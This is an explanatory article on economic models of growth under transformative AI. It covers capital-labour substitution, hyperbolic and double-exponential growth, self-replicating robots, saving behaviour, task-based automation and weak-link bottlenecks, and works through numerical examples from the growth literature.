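# Economic models of the transition to a post-scarcity or singularity-like economy

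## Basic ideas of growth, post-scarcity and economic singularity

Economic models of the transition to a post-scarcity or singularity-like economy describe mathematically how an economy could leave the slow, steady growth that the richest countries have had since the late nineteenth century. Most of them change one assumption of standard growth theory, that production and research need human workers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it almost twentyfold. Jones considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate once machines can perform every task a human can, although he expects tasks that improve slowly, which he calls "weak links", to hold the acceleration back.

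### Output, capital, labour and technology

Output (Y) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Capital (K) is the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment that people have produced and use to produce more. Labour (L) is the amount of human work. People can turn part of this year's output into new capital by saving and investing it, but higher output does not bring more workers in today's rich countries, and this difference matters for all the models.

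Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Suppose that output rises by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and that a third of national income goes to the owners of capital and the rest to workers. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth (a third of 3%) and labour for about 0.7 (two thirds of 1%). The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, it includes the effects of better technology and organisation, but also any errors in measuring the other quantities.

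A production function is a rule that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. The one in Trammell and Korinek (2020), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the field that its two authors have since rewritten, is

Y = F(AK, BL)

Here A is the productivity of capital and B is the productivity of labour. If B doubles, each worker can do what two did before, so the economy produces as much as it would with twice the workforce. Economists therefore call AK effective capital and BL effective labour.

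Economists usually make two assumptions about the production function. The first is that doubling both inputs doubles output, since a second identical economy could produce as much as the original. The second is that adding more of only one input raises output by less and less. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the second assumption with a workplace that keeps buying machines for the same staff. Eventually everyone is fully occupied with the machines they already have, and another machine adds very little.

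In a competitive market, firms pay each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output. Under the first assumption, these payments add up to total output, so the labour share (the fraction of national income that workers receive) and the capital share (the fraction that owners of capital receive) sum to one.

### How easily capital can replace labour

Most of the disagreement between the models comes from the value they assume for the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. It is how much the ratio between two inputs changes, in per cent, when their relative price changes by one per cent.

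The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines who gains when one input becomes abundant. If capital becomes 1% more plentiful relative to labour, its relative price must fall by 1/σ per cent before firms will use all of it. If σ is 0.5, the price falls by 2%, more than the quantity rose, so the owners of capital receive a smaller share of income. If σ is 2, the price falls by only 0.5%, and their share grows. Two inputs are called gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the difference with consumer goods. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods easily replace handmade goods, so people spent a larger share on factory goods as these became plentiful.

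For calculation, economists often assume that σ stays the same however much of each input there is. The production function then takes the form

Y = [α(AK)^ρ + (1 − α)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^α (BL)^(1 − α), in which capital's share is always α. An example economy starts with one unit each of effective capital, effective labour and output, and a capital share of one third. Its capital stock then grows a hundredfold while its workforce and technology stay the same.

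- With σ = 0.5, output rises from 1 to 1.49. No further amount of capital can lift it above 1.5, because labour has become the bottleneck. Capital's share falls from 33% to 0.5%.
- With σ = 1, output rises to 4.6 and capital's share stays at a third. There is no ceiling, but each later doubling of the capital stock adds only 26% to output.
- With σ = 2, output rises to 16 and capital's share to 83%. Another hundredfold increase in capital would multiply output by a further 72, so output is close to growing in step with capital and labour hardly restrains it.

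Present-day economies appear to belong with the first two cases. Trammell and Korinek's survey (2023, revised 2025) puts σ between capital and labour at no more than one, based on a 2022 review of the estimates. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that capital and labour are already gross substitutes, but this is a minority view and is hard to reconcile with the absence of any acceleration in growth.

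### Kaldor's regularities

In 1957 and 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor described patterns that he believed any theory of growth should reproduce. The two most relevant here are that output per person grows at a steady rate over long periods and that labour's share of income stays roughly the same.

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, point out that Kaldor's 1961 paper summarised patterns others had documented and presented no data of its own. They therefore tested the patterns on postwar American and British data. Constant trends fitted most of the series reasonably well. In the United States, capital was worth about 2.9 times annual GDP and earned a gross return of about 11%. Multiplying the two gives a capital share of about 32%, which leaves 68% for labour. But growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the American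 labour share has fallen since 1990. The British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to about two thirds. Kaldor's patterns are thus good approximations for the industrial age, before which world growth was much slower.

Both follow if labour is the scarce complement of capital and technology raises the productivity of labour. If σ is below one, saving alone cannot keep income per person rising. As capital accumulates while effective labour stays fixed, output approaches a ceiling (as in the first example above) and capital's share falls towards zero. Better machines that only raise A do not help for long, because a higher A has the same effect as more capital.

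A rise in B raises the ceiling. Suppose that B grows by 2% a year, the number of workers is constant and people save a constant fraction s of output. Ignoring depreciation, capital grows at the rate sY/K. If capital grows more slowly than effective labour, Y/K rises and capital growth speeds up, while if capital grows faster, Y/K falls and its growth slows. The economy therefore settles where capital, effective labour and output all grow at 2% a year. If people save 6% of output, for example, this happens when the capital stock is worth three years of output. The ratio of effective capital to effective labour is then constant, so the shares of income going to capital and labour are too, and wages rise by 2% a year along with output per worker.

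Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that steady growth of this kind requires technology that augments labour. Trammell and Korinek add that saving must be high enough for capital to keep pace, which means that sA must be at least as large as the growth rate of B. They cite Daron Acemoglu's work to explain why technology would take this form. When labour is the scarcer input, inventions that augment it tend to be more profitable. This argument depends on capital and labour being complements, and it would no longer hold if machines became gross substitutes for workers.

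### Three kinds of growth path

An economy that leaves Kaldor's path for faster growth can follow several paths, which differ greatly in the long run. The yearly growth rate is constant under exponential growth, grows exponentially under double-exponential growth, and rises with the level of output under hyperbolic growth. In the table, all three start at 2% a year. The growth rate rises by 2% of itself each year in the double-exponential case and is proportional to output in the hyperbolic case. Each cell shows output relative to the start, with the growth rate at that moment in brackets.

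| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 1.9 (3.3%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 3.4 (4.5%) | 5.0 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.6 (5.4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 595 (14.8%) | undefined |

After 25 years the two accelerating paths are still hard to tell apart. They differ in how long output takes to double. On the exponential path every doubling takes about 35 years. On the hyperbolic path the first takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25 and so on. These intervals add up to exactly 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Doublings also become quicker on the double-exponential path (26 years, then 17, then 13), but the intervals shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so output has a finite value at every date.

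In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their simplest example of the second type is the equation dA/dt = A^(1 + φ), where A is the overall level of technology and φ is the strength of the feedback from technology to its own growth. For any positive φ, however small, technology becomes infinite at the date t* = 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level. The starting growth rate is A₀^φ, so if technology initially grows at 2% a year, it becomes infinite after 50 years when φ is 1, 100 years when φ is 0.5 and 500 years when φ is 0.1.

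Infinite output is physically impossible, so Trammell and Korinek treat the hyperbolic path as something an economy might roughly follow for a while, until land, energy or some other limit constrains growth.

### Singularity, explosive growth and post-scarcity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) defines the singularity in economic terms, as a boundary that rapid progress in computing and artificial intelligence might cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply as improvements spread ever faster through the economy. His tests on American data suggested that the boundary was not near. Double-exponential growth would satisfy this definition, even though it never produces infinite output in finite time. In the strict mathematical sense, "singularity" refers only to hyperbolic growth.

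Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. This is about ten times the present rate, and world output would double in under three years instead of more than twenty. The definition depends only on the speed of growth, so an economy growing at a constant 35% would qualify even though its growth never accelerated. The hyperbolic economy in the table, whose growth does accelerate, would remain below the threshold for about 46 of its 50 years.

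Post-scarcity is a state in which goods are so plentiful that people can satisfy most of their wants at almost no cost. Stronger versions of the idea require that more wants be met. Post-scarcity and a singularity could each occur without the other, because a singularity concerns how fast output grows rather than how much there is relative to what people want.

John Maynard Keynes described post-scarcity without a singularity in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the more advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought this could solve the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. An eightfold rise over a hundred years requires growth of only 2.1% a year. His argument depends mainly on the claim that people's absolute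 needs, those they feel whatever their neighbours have, can be satisfied, although the desire to be superior to others may be insatiable.

*Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay by the economist Robin Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, describes the opposite case. Hanson suggests that with machines as capable as people, the world economy might double every week to every month. If machines took over every task, however, wages could fall so low that most people could not live on them. Owners of land and of machine-making businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, but people who owned neither would face scarcity despite the rapid growth.

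Five conditions decide whether an economy could reach either state, and each economic model focuses on one or more of them. Labour must be replaceable, either because σ rises above one or because machines can do every task at a worthwhile cost. The other inputs must be replicable, or land and minerals could become the new bottleneck. Returns to research matter because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than automated research effort. Investment must be large enough to build the machines, because even self-copying machines will not multiply if their owners consume all the output. Demand matters too, as Nordhaus shows that if people spend a growing share of their income on goods from slowly improving sectors, growth in total consumption falls towards the growth rate of those sectors, however fast the others advance.

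## Growth when machines can replace workers in production

The first condition for leaving Kaldor's path is that labour must be replaceable. The simplest model of an economy where machines can replace workers everywhere adds the two inputs together:

Y = AK + BL

This is the constant-elasticity function with σ infinite, so ρ equals one. A firm can swap workers for machines at the same rate however many machines it already has. Trammell and Korinek point out that A is then the replication rate of capital, or the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

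### Perfect substitution

In an ordinary economy, diminishing returns reduce output per unit of capital until saving only just replaces the machines that wear out. Under perfect substitution, output per unit of capital is A + BL/K. The second term shrinks as capital accumulates, but A remains, so returns stop falling. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

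g_K = s(A + BL/K) − d

This approaches sA − d as capital becomes abundant. Growth can then continue without any new technology, provided that sA is larger than d.

Suppose A is 0.5, people save 40% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital growth then approaches 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year. The table shows such an economy starting with 100 units of capital and a workforce that produces 100 units of output, with A, B and L constant.

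| Year | Capital | Output | Labour's share | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 67% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 1,377 | 788 | 12.7% | 15.6% |
| 20 | 7,098 | 3,649 | 2.7% | 15.1% |
| 30 | 32,740 | 16,470 | 0.6% | 15.0% |

Workers earn 100 units in every row, but their share of income goes to zero because the rest of the economy grows. Their share would still go to zero if B rose, as long as capital grew faster than effective labour.

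The 15% depends heavily on the value of A. Under perfect substitution, A is also the gross return on capital, which was only about 11% in the postwar American data of Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi. With A at 0.11, even a saving rate of 40% would add only 4.4% to the capital stock each year, less than the 5% that wears out, and growth from accumulation alone would stop. Machines that replace workers could be far more productive than today's average capital, which includes houses and offices, but nobody has measured by how much. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) uses a benchmark growth rate of 18% a year for a fully automated economy and shows that quite different assumptions produce it, such as an A of 0.5 with 56% of output invested and 10% depreciation, or an A of 0.92 with 25% invested and 5% depreciation. He has no credible estimate of A for a capital stock that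 would include robots and data centres as well as the mines and power systems needed to reproduce them.

Improvements in A have a much larger effect here than in an ordinary economy. If A doubles from 0.5 to 1, the growth rate of capital rises from 15% to 35%, because saving contributes 40% instead of 20% while depreciation stays at 5%. If A grows at a steady rate g_A, the growth rate of capital before depreciation, sA, rises exponentially, so capital grows double-exponentially. At 2% a year, A takes about 35 years to double. In that time the capital stock grows about 3,900-fold (leaving out labour's small contribution), compared with about 180-fold if A had stayed at 0.5.

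Inventors would also have good reason to raise A, the productivity of capital. Trammell and Korinek note that Acemoglu's argument about the direction of invention now favours capital, because capital is the more plentiful input and labour no longer holds it back. If improving capital and improving labour cost the same, it is usually efficient to improve only capital.

### Imperfect substitution

Machines can have these effects without being perfect substitutes for workers. With the constant-elasticity function, output per unit of capital is

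Y/K = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)(BL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If σ is above one, ρ is between zero and one. As capital accumulates, the labour term again shrinks to zero and Y/K falls towards a floor of α^(1/ρ)A, so the growth rate of capital approaches sα^(1/ρ)A − d. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the labour term grows without limit as capital accumulates and Y/K falls towards zero.

The floor exists for every σ above one, but its height varies greatly. The next table uses the previous section's example economy, in which capital's share starts at one third. The last column shows how much effective capital must grow, relative to effective labour, to cut labour's share from 67% to 10%.

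| σ | Floor on Y/K, relative to the start (A constant) | Growth in capital that cuts labour's share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.4% | 1.9 million times |
| 2 | 11% | 324 times |
| Infinite | 33% | 18 times |

At σ = 1.25, capital accumulation alone could not plausibly sustain growth, because output per unit of capital would fall too low to cover depreciation. But if technology, A, grows steadily, the floor on output per unit of capital rises with it and eventually exceeds any fixed rate of depreciation. Growth is then double-exponential, as it is under perfect substitution. An elasticity slightly above one therefore leads to the same long-run path, though reaching it may take a very long time.

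Trammell and Korinek kept these results when they revised their survey. In 2023, they wrote that self-replicating capital "typically speeds up growth and lowers the labor share". They called the effect robust in their 2025 revision and repeated this conclusion unchanged in the abstract of their 2026 article in the *Annual Review of Economics*. In later lecture slides, Korinek also keeps the survey's distinction between self-reproducing machines, which this section covers, and self-improving machines.

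### Nordhaus's two routes to acceleration

Nordhaus built a numerical version of the case with σ = 1.25. Capital in his model is information capital, such as computers and software, and he counts all other capital together with labour. The amount of labour is constant, people save a constant fraction of output, and the productivity of information capital rises by 10% a year. In his simulation, output growth rises beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year around when capital's share of income passes 80%.

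The long delay comes from the low elasticity. Output growth equals capital's share multiplied by the growth of effective capital, so rapid progress in computing contributes little while that share is small. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises at ρ times the growth of effective capital per worker. If the capital stock grows by 3% a year and its productivity by 10%, the ratio rises by 0.2 × 13%, or 2.6% a year, and takes about 27 years to double. Once capital earns most of the income, nearly all of the 10% goes into output growth. Higher output also pays for more information capital, which speeds up growth further. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes.

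Nordhaus also describes a demand-side route to faster growth. Consumers buy information and handicrafts, and producers make both with the same input, but productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is 1.25, spending on information relative to handicrafts rises by 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5% a year. Starting from 2% of spending, roughly the share of computers in 2000, information would take more than 150 years to reach half. Total consumption growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it can approach 10% but never exceed it. The supply-side route has no such ceiling because the fast-improving good is also used to produce more of itself.

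Both routes require an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, which most current estimates do not support. The supply-side model therefore shows what would happen if capital and labour became more substitutable, but it doesn't explain why they would.

### How rising wages could bring automation about

One explanation is that wages rise until it is worth buying machines that can do everything a worker does. This requires no breakthrough in robotics if people can already build such machines, but only at too great an expense for firms to use them while wages are low. Trammell and Korinek trace the general point that high wages encourage automation to H. J. Habakkuk's 1962 work on nineteenth-century technology, and credit Robin Hanson (2001) and Sasaki (2023) with applying it to machines that could do all tasks.

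Their model divides capital into ordinary equipment, which helps workers, and robots, which replace them. With A now standing for technology in general, output is

Y = A(zK)^α [L + θ(1 − z)K]^(1 − α)

Here z is the fraction of capital used as equipment, and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when firms use it as a robot. A robot that replaces one worker therefore costs 1/θ. Before anyone builds robots, z equals one and the function is an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function. Another unit of equipment then adds αY/K to output, and another worker adds (1 − α)Y/L. Turning one unit of equipment into robots gains θ(1 − α)Y/L and loses αY/K, so it pays once

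K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1 − α)

With α at one third, robots become profitable once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Suppose a robot that could do everything a worker does cost $10 million, and capital per worker were $250,000. Capital per worker would have to reach $5 million, which would take 150 years at 2% growth a year. If capital were worth three years of output, wages at that point would be about $1.1 million a year, the same as the return on $10 million of equipment. A $1 million robot would become profitable after 35 years.

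Beyond the threshold, firms divide their capital so that equipment and robots earn the same return, and the production function becomes

Y = Aα^α(1 − α)^(1 − α) · [θ^(1 − α)K + θ^(−α)L]

This function is linear in K and L, so for any further investment, capital and labour have become perfect substitutes. An economy whose elasticity of substitution had always been one reaches Y = AK + BL because its capital stock grew, with no change in how well machines imitate people.

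The acceleration would be gradual if nothing else changed. Suppose output grows by 2% a year at the threshold, 5% of capital wears out each year, α is one third, and θ and the saving rate stay fixed. Output growth would then reach only about 2.9% after 50 years and 5.7% after 100. Falling robot prices would bring the threshold sooner and make growth accelerate faster afterwards. In one of Latham-Proença's cases, the cost of machines halves every three years. At that pace, the $10 million robot would become profitable in 12 years instead of 150. Expectations of automation in the near future therefore depend on θ rising quickly, while the argument from wages supports only the claim that automation will happen eventually.

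Even the weaker claim requires the cost of the machines to stay limited while wages rise, which is a demanding assumption. Trammell and Korinek assume this by fixing the price of a robot at 1/θ units of output. But if making robots required human work, their price would rise with wages, and automation could remain unprofitable indefinitely.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021) state the requirement as a "self-replication condition" in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*. In their example, robot makers combine equipment and tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. A human performs one unit of a task and a robot performs ν units. However much equipment the factory has, one unit of tasks yields at most two robots, so a robot can make at most 2ν robots. If ν is one half or less, robots cannot reproduce themselves without human help, and nobody builds any. Long-run growth then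 stops because the model has no technical progress, and labour keeps half of national income.

If ν is above one half, the price of robots has an upper limit. In the example's equations, this limit is 66 times the rental price of a unit of equipment when ν is 0.6, and 5.8 times when ν is one. With enough saving, every growing sector then moves towards full automation and labour's share falls to zero. This happens even though equipment and tasks are gross complements in robot production, so a low elasticity inside individual industries does not rule out this outcome. If the elasticity in robot production is one or more, the condition always holds.

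Ray and Mookherjee assume, without trying to demonstrate it, that machines can do every task. They also separate technical feasibility from economic viability. A burger chain, for example, may employ people because wages are low, even though machines could do the work. That distinction supports the argument from rising wages, but it doesn't establish that a machine exists for every job, and customers for some goods, such as live music, may be paying partly for a human performer. Engineering could plausibly make the assumption true eventually, but nobody has yet shown that a complete robot economy, from mining to maintenance, could reproduce itself at a bounded cost.

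### Machines that replace labour only in making machines

The models described so far produce a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, points out that this fixes the price of capital goods relative to consumption goods, and so leaves out the possibility that automation goes much further in one sector than in the other. Trammell and Korinek build on Ray and Mookherjee's emphasis on self-replicating capital to give an example of fast growth with a constant labour share. The example is an exception to Ray and Mookherjee's main result, in which the labour share goes to zero.

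Suppose that machines can build machines without human help, so that capital grows at sA − d, where s is now the fraction of capital used to make more capital. Consumption goods still need people:

C = [(1 − s)K]^α L^(1 − α)

With the earlier values, capital grows by 15% a year. If α is one third, consumption grows by a third of that, or 5%. Workers receive two thirds of the income from consumption goods however much capital there is. Their share of all income, including the value of new machines, is about 55% and is also constant. The price of capital goods relative to consumption goods falls by 10% a year, an adjustment that models with a single good leave out. If A also rises, consumption growth accelerates while labour's share stays the same.

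The constant labour share depends on an elasticity (σ) of exactly one in the consumption sector. With σ below one, labour would become a bottleneck for consumption, and with σ above one, its share would fall towards zero. Even small departures from one matter, but their effects build slowly. After a century of capital growth at 15% a year, labour's share of the income from consumption goods would be 34% if σ were 1.1 and 91% if it were 0.9. Since nothing in the theory holds the elasticity at one, Trammell and Korinek treat the constant share as a technical possibility and set it aside. It is a better approximation over a few decades. At σ = 1.1, labour's share would still be about 60% after 20 years.

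The elasticity could also change as people become richer. Trammell illustrates this with a utility function, a formula for how satisfied people are with what they consume:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is goods made by machines and L is services that only people can provide. The machine-made goods can contribute ten times as much to satisfaction as the services, but the value of an extra unit falls sharply once they are abundant. With L fixed at one, labour receives 9% of spending when K is one, 52% when K is five and 99% when K is ten. Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall in the long run, mainly because inventors will keep finding new goods for capital to produce. His function leaves this out because it holds the list of goods fixed.

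### Whether people would save enough

The examples above assumed a constant saving rate. If people decided they had enough and consumed all the output, the capital stock would shrink as machines wore out, however productive they were.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) distinguishes two kinds of economy by what limits saving. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits the rate of return, since they stop adding to their capital when the return no longer compensates them for waiting. In the fast mode, the return stays high and only the world's wealth limits investment. Automation could move an economy from the slow mode to the fast one because it stops the return on capital from falling as capital accumulates.

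A higher return does not necessarily lead people to save a larger fraction of their income. It increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes savers richer, so they can afford to consume more now. Trammell and Korinek's answer to the objection relies on the Euler equation, which describes an investor who cannot gain by shifting consumption between dates:

c₀^(−η) = e^(−δt) · R_t · c_t^(−η)

The left side is the value of consuming one more unit today, and the right side is the value of investing it until year t, when it has grown to R_t units. The discount rate δ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η = 2, someone who consumes twice as much values another unit a quarter as highly.

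If A is constant, invested wealth grows at A − d, and the equation implies that consumption grows at (A − d − δ)/η. With A at 0.5, depreciation at 5% and a discount rate of 4%, an investor with η = 2 chooses growth of 20.5% a year and saves 51% of output. An investor with η = 5 saves only 26%, but consumption still grows by 8.2% a year. If A is 1, the investor with η = 5 saves 23% and growth rises to 18.2%. As A increases, the saving rate approaches 1/η, so it never falls to zero. Steady growth in A makes R_t grow double-exponentially, and consumption must do the same for the equation to hold. As long as η stays below some fixed limit, a lower saving rate can therefore slow the acceleration but cannot prevent it.

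The reply fails if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as consumption grows. This describes people whose wants can be satisfied. If utility is 1 − e^(−c), which has the same form as each part of Trammell's function, then η equals c, and the Euler equation implies that consumption rises by A − d − δ units a year. This is a fixed amount if A is constant. If A grows by 2% a year, consumption growth also approaches 2%. Net saving falls towards zero, and the economy ends up growing no faster than today's, even with perfectly self-replicating machines.

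Satiation could stop the acceleration, however, only if it affected nearly everyone who owns capital. Ray and Mookherjee's growth result requires only one group of households patient enough to keep investing at the return that automated production offers. Trammell gives the example of a philanthropist who values creating happy artificial minds without limit. Such a person would keep saving after others had stopped and could eventually own most of the capital.

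The Euler equation also assumes an investor who lives forever or cares about descendants as much as about a future self. Jeffrey Sachs and co-authors study an economy of successive generations, where neither assumption need hold. They find that more productive robots can, after a generation, reduce both robot output and total output, leaving all future generations worse off. The robots lower the wages of the workers they compete with, who then have less to invest. This outcome is most likely when people discount the future heavily, when robot-made goods are close substitutes for those made by people, and when production without robots relies more on traditional capital.

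## Growth when some tasks still need people

Perfect substitution describes an economy in which machines can already do all the work, but automation has so far arrived task by task. The combine harvester replaced the people who threshed grain by hand, but somebody still had to drive it, repair it and sell the crop. Economists model this process by treating production as a list of tasks, some of which machines can do and the rest of which people must do. They then study how output changes as machines become able to do more of the tasks.

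### From tasks to a production function

Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. In its simplest form, output is the product of all the tasks, each raised to a power that measures its importance, and the powers add up to one. Workers do a task until somebody automates it, and from then on capital does it instead. Collecting the automated tasks together gives the Cobb-Douglas function

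Y = AK^α L^(1 − α)

Here A stands for technology in general, and α is the combined importance of the automated tasks. If technology improves at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run, because some of the extra output is invested in more capital. Automation raises α, so it should raise both capital's share of income and the growth rate. If g is 1.33% a year, raising α from one third to one half would raise growth from 2% to 2.7%. Aghion and colleagues object that this conflicts with Kaldor's regularities, because automation continued throughout the twentieth century.

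Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo answer this objection by supposing that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues keep the list of tasks fixed and change how the tasks combine. They make them gross complements, so that plenty of one task cannot make up for too little of another:

Y = [∫ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

X_i is the amount of task i, and i runs from 0 to 1. From here on, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks rather than between capital and labour.

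Let b be the share of tasks that machines do. If firms spread capital and labour evenly, each automated task gets K/b units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. Output is then

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the terms in b turns this into the familiar constant-elasticity function:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A = b^(−1/(1 − σ)) and B = (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ))

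A is again the productivity of capital and B the productivity of labour. Both exponents are negative when σ is below one, so automating more tasks (raising b) lowers A and raises B. The same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so each of those gets more labour, while the same machines are spread over more tasks. If σ were above one, both effects on productivity would reverse.

The table shows an economy with three units of capital, one unit of labour and σ = 0.5.

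| Share of tasks automated (b) | Capital productivity (A) | Labour productivity (B) | Output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 75% | 1.8 | 16 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 100 | 3.6 | 4% |

### When capital becomes the scarce input

Output falls in the last row of the table because there is too little capital for so many tasks. Aghion and colleagues give the condition for automation to raise output:

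K/b > L/(1 − b)

Each automated task must have more capital than each remaining task has labour. When 75% of tasks are automated, the two amounts are equal, at four units per task. Automating more tasks would take capital from tasks where it is worth more than the labour it would replace.

Firms would instead leave the extra capability unused and hold b at K/(K + L), which makes output equal to K + L. Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes at the margin, as in the previous section, even though the tasks are complements.

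An advance in AI could therefore have a delayed effect if it came faster than capital could accumulate. Suppose new machines could suddenly do 95% of all tasks. The economy in the table would still automate only 75% of tasks, and it would not reach 95% until its capital stock had grown from 3 units to 19. Until then, growth would depend on how quickly people saved and built machines, and further expanding the range of tasks machines could do would not raise growth.

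### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When goods are gross complements, spending shifts towards those that have not become cheaper, so sectors with slow productivity growth can limit the growth of the whole economy.

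In the task model, the cost disease works against automation's tendency to raise capital's share. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share is

(b/(1 − b))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^ρ

Automation increases the ratio by raising b. Capital accumulation reduces it, because ρ is negative and the price of automated work falls faster than its quantity rises.

The two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, labour productivity B grows at the rate x/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year is enough for 2% growth. As long as people save enough, capital also grows by 2% a year, while labour per remaining task rises by only 1%, so capital never becomes the scarce input. If capital is worth three years of output, its share of income settles at one third. An economy could therefore stay on Kaldor's path while the share of tasks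 that people do shrinks towards zero.

This result requires σ to be below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026) support that assumption in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* with data on the income that computers earn. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The data were released in December 2024, so they leave out the most recent spending on computing for AI.

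Jones and Tonetti also use the many estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks excludes that effect, so it should be lower.

### How much a weak link holds back output

Economists often explain weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of development after the O-ring. Economists can use the task model to calculate how much a weak link matters.

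Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that earn a share s of national income, and nothing else changes. These tasks drop out of the production function, because an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The other tasks made up 1 − s of the original sum, so output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, making a good that accounts for a share s of GDP free and unlimited would multiply output by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. The gain depends heavily on σ when s is large.

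| Income share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use one third as a rough figure for all cognitive work, assuming it earns half of workers' pay. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, describes a later calculation in which cognitive work makes up 50% of inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19%. This matches the table's result for σ = 0.2.

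These figures probably understate the gain, because they hold the output of all other tasks fixed. Many of the people whose work became free would move to the remaining tasks. If every released input were as productive in its new use as the inputs already there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, making half of the economy free would then multiply output by four instead of two. This is an upper limit, because not all programmers would make good electricians or nurses, so the gain depends heavily on retraining.

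Weak links also mean that damage to a task lowers output more than a proportional improvement raises it. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in a task that earns 2% of income raises output by 1.8%, while a drop to a tenth of its original level cuts output by 15%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones concludes that weak links could make AI's risks arrive sooner. A criminal who used AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

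Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that when tasks within a firm are complementary, the firm may have to automate several of them together, even if the machines improve smoothly. Automation could then proceed in jumps, which would make past rates of automation a less reliable guide to future ones.

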